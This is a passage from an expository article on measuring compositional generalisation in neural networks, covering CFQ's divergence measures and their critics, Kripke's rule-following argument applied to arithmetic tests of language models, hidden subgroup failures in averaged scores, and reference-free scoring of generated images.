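In the grid, each shape makes up a quarter of the shapes in both sets, and the same is true of the colours. Counted together, each of the eight elements has a share of 1/8 in both sets, so

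$$D_{\text{elements}} = 1 - 8 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{8}\right)^{0.5}\left(\tfrac{1}{8}\right)^{0.5} = 0$$

No pair occurs in both sets, so every term in the sum for combinations is zero and $D_{\text{combinations}} = 1$. The purple test also has a combination divergence of 1, but its element divergence is 0.5 because the shapes match and the colours don't overlap. The element divergence therefore distinguishes the two tests.

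The small $\alpha$ for combinations makes the measure sensitive to leaks. Suppose the four diagonal pairs are accidentally included in the training set and each makes up 1% of it. The sum becomes $4 \times 0.01^{0.1} \times 0.25^{0.9} \approx 0.72$, and the combination divergence falls from 1 to 0.28. With $\alpha = 0.5$ it would fall only to 0.8. Keysers and colleagues chose the smaller value because whether a combination occurs in training at all matters more than how often it occurs.

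### CFQ then and now

They used the measure to build CFQ (Compositional Freebase Questions), a set of 239,357 questions about films, people and companies that a model has to translate into database queries. A program generated the questions from 443 rules. The elements are the rules, and the combinations are the ways the program applied them together. In a simplified example, a model might train on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", then be tested on "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" and "Who produced Inception?".

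A search program adds questions to the training and test sets one at a time, keeping the element divergence at or below 0.02 while making the combination divergence as high as it can. It reached about 0.7. An earlier method, which trains on short outputs and tests on long ones, gives only 0.18 on the same questions. The table shows the original accuracies in per cent, for CFQ and for a new split of SCAN:

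| Network | CFQ, random split | CFQ, maximum divergence | SCAN, random split | SCAN, maximum divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 97.4 | 14.9 | 99.9 | 6.1 |
| Transformer | 98.5 | 17.9 | 100.0 | 1.1 |
| Universal Transformer | 98.0 | 18.9 | 99.9 | 1.2 |

Splits with intermediate divergence gave intermediate accuracy. Combination divergence accounted for 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy between splits, while differences in length accounted for 11% to 22%. Keysers and colleagues concluded that combination divergence seemed to capture the core difficulty for these networks. *-CFQ* (2020) describes the same negative relationship between divergence and accuracy for networks designed to recombine parts and for the pretrained model T5.

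By 2022, the best specialised architecture had raised accuracy on the maximum-divergence splits to almost 91%. Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models*, then reached 95% without training a model on the task. They prompted a large language model to break each question into simpler ones and translate these in order of difficulty. For each question, a program chose 4 to 35 worked examples for the prompt from a pool of 1,000, which was about 1% of the training set. A similar method scored 99.2% on COGS.

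The 2019 results therefore apply to particular networks trained from scratch and do not establish a limit on neural networks in general. But the 95% is not quite comparable with them, because the language model may have seen similar queries in pretraining. The researchers also replaced the database's codes with readable names and wrote prompts that showed the model how to break a sentence into parts, so some of the knowledge of how parts combine came from them rather than from the CFQ training set.

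Other papers have applied the measure to data that was not generated by a program. *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (2020) defines combinations from the target queries alone, so the method works on questions written by people. It also requires every element to appear at least once in training. *Sequential Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2024) uses the 97 verb classes and 300 noun classes in a set of annotated videos as the elements.

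### What the measure misses

A tester can make the grid harder by holding out a second diagonal, which leaves eight training pairs, or a third, which leaves four. If the test pairs stay the same, the element divergence stays at 0 and the combination divergence at 1. With only four training pairs, however, each shape appears in only one colour. If all red things are stars, "red" could be a name for the shape, so the data no longer determine what a red circle looks like. The divergences do not reflect this loss of coverage, although coverage had a large effect on Jeong and colleagues' generators.

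The measure can even point in the wrong direction. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, kept the test fixed and varied the training set. They used the COGS test that moves phrases like "a cat on a mat" from object to subject. They then added other kinds of noun phrase to the training sentences, but never the tested one. Each row below includes the additions above it:

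| Added to training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| More sentences of the original kinds | 1.7 |
| "A dog eating a bone", as subject | 6.2 |
| The same kind of phrase as object | 16.8 |
| Adjectives | 26.0 |
| Relative clauses, as in "a mouse that walked" | 55.4 |
| Plurals | 69.3 |
| New verb tenses | 73.3 |
| Two artificial kinds of noun phrase | 92.4 |

The first row controls for the size of the training set. The new tenses add no noun phrases, and their small effect is well within the variation between runs. The other additions probably help because they show that whatever can be an object can also be a subject.

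In a similar experiment with 120 versions of SCAN, Moisio and colleagues found that accuracy rose with both divergences. For a withheld verb, the correlation between accuracy and combination divergence was 0.94, whereas in CFQ accuracy fell as combination divergence rose. The grid shows how accuracy and divergence can rise together. If the tester adds four more colours to the training set, each paired with every shape, and leaves the test unchanged, the original colours make up a smaller share of the training images. Element divergence then rises from 0 to 0.17, far above the limit of 0.02 used for CFQ. But the test has probably become easier, because the new images are further evidence that any shape can have any colour.

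Moisio and colleagues conclude that combination divergence is too vague to be a general measure. It still works well as a check on the design because it detects unfamiliar parts and leaked combinations. But it is unreliable as a measure of difficulty unless the tester also reports how much the training set varies.

The COGS experiment also bears on a dispute about fairness. Geiger and colleagues argued in 2019 that a training set is fair only if it shows every operation with every type of input that the test will require. By that standard, a test that moves a whole phrase type into a new position is unfair. Moisio and colleagues reply that people can understand sentences whose subjects have a structure they have never encountered. Their results suggest that training data can support an answer more or less strongly. The original COGS sentences gave a learner little reason to expect "a cat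 on a mat" as a subject, and the same architecture succeeded on the same test when trained on more kinds of noun phrase. The score of 1.7% therefore reflects the training set at least as much as the Transformer.

### "Plus" and "quus"

A more general objection applies even to a test that meets all six conditions. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, take it from the philosopher Saul Kripke's 1982 reading of Wittgenstein. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57 and now has to work out 68 plus 57. The answer seems to be 125. But everything this person has done so far also fits another operation, "quus":

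$$x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Kripke's sceptic accepts that 68 + 57 = 125, but asks which fact about the person's past makes it true that they meant addition by "plus", so that 125 is the right answer rather than 5.

Barman and colleagues apply Kripke's rule-following argument to language models. A training set is finite, so infinitely many rules fit it. Testing with larger numbers adds examples but still doesn't single out one rule. If a model answers 125 to 68 + 57, it isn't following quus, which departs from addition at 57, but it could be following a version that departs at 1,000.

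They add a more practical worry, which is that some benchmarks labelled OOD may lie so close to the training data that they reward robustness to small changes. To show the difference, they trained models to add numbers of up to $n$ digits. Near-OOD problems have one or two digits more than that, and far-OOD problems have three or four more. The table gives the percentage of sums that were entirely correct:

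| Model | $n$ | Help with numbers | In-distribution | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 6 | None | 30.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-2 small | 6 | Separate columns for digits | 99.5 | 58.3 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 | None | 76.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 | Numerical values added to the text | 98.5 | 73.4 | 10.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 | Markers for each digit's position | 91.8 | 72.9 | 34.2 |
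| Lucie-7B | 30 | None | 98.6 | 13.6 | 2.3 |

The two assisted versions of Qwen are almost equal on near-OOD problems, but on far-OOD problems one scores more than three times as high as the other. A tester who stopped at two extra digits would have missed this difference. However, the models are small, and Barman and colleagues acknowledge that longer numbers test a model's ability to read long numbers as well as its ability to add them.

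### Replies to the objection

One reply is that addition is simpler than quus, which needs a threshold and a special answer. A learner that prefers short rules, like the simplicity-weighted predictor for strings of a's and b's, would therefore choose addition. This gives a person good reason to bet on 125, but it is a weaker reason to believe that a particular network has learned addition, because the network's training may not favour short rules. Which rule is shortest also depends on which operations one takes as basic. Barman and colleagues make a related point about inductive biases in general: a Transformer can in principle carry out any computable procedure, but this doesn't show that it will learn the right one from examples.

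Kripke's own answer is that shared practice makes 125 correct, because a community of speakers accepts it and corrects people who say 5. Barman and colleagues object that a model under test faces only a fixed list of past judgements, and that a community's practice doesn't explain what ability produces the answers. Both points are fair, but to define the set $V(c)$ the tester only needs to know which completions are valid, and the practice of arithmetic settles that. The tester can then investigate empirically whether the model will keep producing valid completions.

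A finite number of random problems can make it very unlikely that a model is following a rival rule that often disagrees with addition. Suppose the rival disagrees on 1% of the problems in the tested range. A model following it would answer 300 randomly drawn problems correctly with a probability of only $0.99^{300} \approx 5\%$. But random testing can't detect a rival that disagrees only outside the tested range, so the range matters more than the number of problems.

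Graded tests extend the range step by step and record how performance changes. Barman and colleagues expect a model that has learned a rule to keep following it on larger inputs, or to get worse gradually because of limits such as memory. A sudden collapse just past the training range suggests that the model learned a rule that works only within that range.

Their own data show why the shape of the decline matters. They gave models a step-by-step procedure for addition and asked for the result and every intermediate state. Qwen3-32B got 90% of the sums right with five digits and 39% with 35 digits. Independent slips at a constant rate per digit would have lowered its score to $0.9^7 \approx 48\%$, so they could explain most of the decline. Llama 3.1 70B fell from 82% to zero, whereas such slips would have left it at about 25%. Something else must have gone wrong, such as the model losing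 its place in a long number.

The intermediate states also give evidence of how the model reached its answers. At five digits, only 24 of Qwen3-32B's 90 correct sums came with a correct record of the procedure. The model presumably found most of the others another way. This shows that it often didn't follow the stated procedure, but it doesn't show that the model can't add.

No finite test can prove that a model follows a rule everywhere. The same is true of tests on people, and of every measurement in science. A claim about generalisation should therefore name the range tested. A benchmark can support the claim that a model "adds correctly up to four digits beyond its training", but not that it "has learned addition".

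### Averages that hide failures

A score can also mislead because it is an average. A generator could score 75% on the grid by drawing each missing pair correctly three times out of four, or by always drawing three of the pairs correctly and never drawing a yellow star. Only the second pattern would indicate a specific fault.

*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a large-scale version of this problem in image and text classification. Models that do better in-distribution usually do better on OOD benchmarks too, and many researchers have taken this as a sign that models rarely rely on misleading cues. Salaudeen and colleagues trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which OOD examples each one got right. They then used a program to search for large groups of these examples on which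 models that did better in-distribution did worse.

On chest X-rays from a hospital system absent from training, the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy was 0.86 across all images but −0.60 in a group of 55,000 images, 77% of the total. Patients in this group more often had certain conditions of the lining around the lungs. In a collection of wildlife photographs, images in the corresponding group more often showed animals partly hidden or photographed in infrared, while those outside it looked more like the training images.

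Three quarters of the images can show the opposite of the overall trend. For example, if a better model loses 1 point on 77% of the images and gains 10 points on the remaining 23%, its average still rises by about 1.5 points.

Two checks suggest that the program did not find the negative correlations by chance, even though it was searching for them. The researchers measured the correlations on models that had played no part in the search, and random groups of the same size kept the positive correlation. The groups ranged from 6% of the examples in a dataset of sketches to more than three quarters of the X-rays, so the problem is more serious in some datasets than in others. This evidence concerns classifiers, but completion tests have the same weakness. On Mészáros and colleagues' $a^n b^n$ prompts, for example, a respectable average could hide failure on every prompt that lacks an "a". Reporting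 the score separately for each type of fixed part would reveal this without any further testing.

### Scoring without a reference

The requirement that a standard settle which outputs are valid is hardest to meet for images. The usual measures of image quality compare generated pictures with real ones of the same kind, but there may be no real pictures of a truly new combination. Demirel, Maiorca and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Sample Quality in Conditional Generation under Compositional Shift*, prove that without further assumptions, the training data can't determine the full range of correct pictures for a missing combination. They therefore score two things that can be assessed from the training data.

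The first is realism, which measures how far a picture lies from the real training pictures as a whole. The other is faithfulness to each requested attribute. A pretrained vision network turns each picture into a list of numbers, which makes it possible to measure how far a generated picture lies from the average real picture with a given attribute value. For each attribute, the score uses the difference between two such distances:

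$$\text{margin} = (\text{distance to requested value}) - (\text{distance to nearest alternative})$$

A negative margin means the picture is closer to the requested value than to any alternative. For a red circle, one margin compares red with the other colours and another compares circle with the other shapes, so the method doesn't need real red circles.

The guarantee behind this method requires the training data to include a reference combination and every combination that differs from it in only one attribute. In the grid, these form one complete row and one complete column. Holding out the diagonal removes a pair from every row and column, so the guarantee doesn't apply, although a tester could still calculate the score. The guarantee's requirement would be met if the first row and column stayed complete and only the other three diagonal pairs were held out. But then the test contains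 no circles and nothing red, and the element divergence rises to 0.17 if every training pair has equally many images. A tester can keep the row and column complete and still lower the divergence by making their pairs rare in training.

Demirel and colleagues tried the score on faces with four yes-or-no attributes, such as smiling and wearing glasses. They trained the generators on five of the 16 combinations. Filtering by the score kept 55% to 59% of the generated faces, and the excess distance of these faces from real photographs was 39% to 44% lower than that of a random selection of the same size. The researchers used real photographs of the requested combinations only for this check. On microscope images of cells, the filter kept just 4% to 6% of the generated images, and the improvement was similar.

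Some of these comparisons used the same vision network for both the score and the check, which favours the method. A separate check on the cell images used measurements of shape and texture. In that check, selecting by the score removed 18% to 29% of the excess distance for unseen combinations, a smaller but more convincing gain.

The realism part of the score measures how ordinary a picture is, much as the perplexity check does for answers written under a ban, so it may give a low score to a correct but unusual picture of a new combination. The faithfulness part checks each attribute separately, so it could miss errors in how the attributes relate. The score is therefore better for discarding bad pictures than for certifying good ones, and a benchmark that relies on it still needs people to check a sample of the results.
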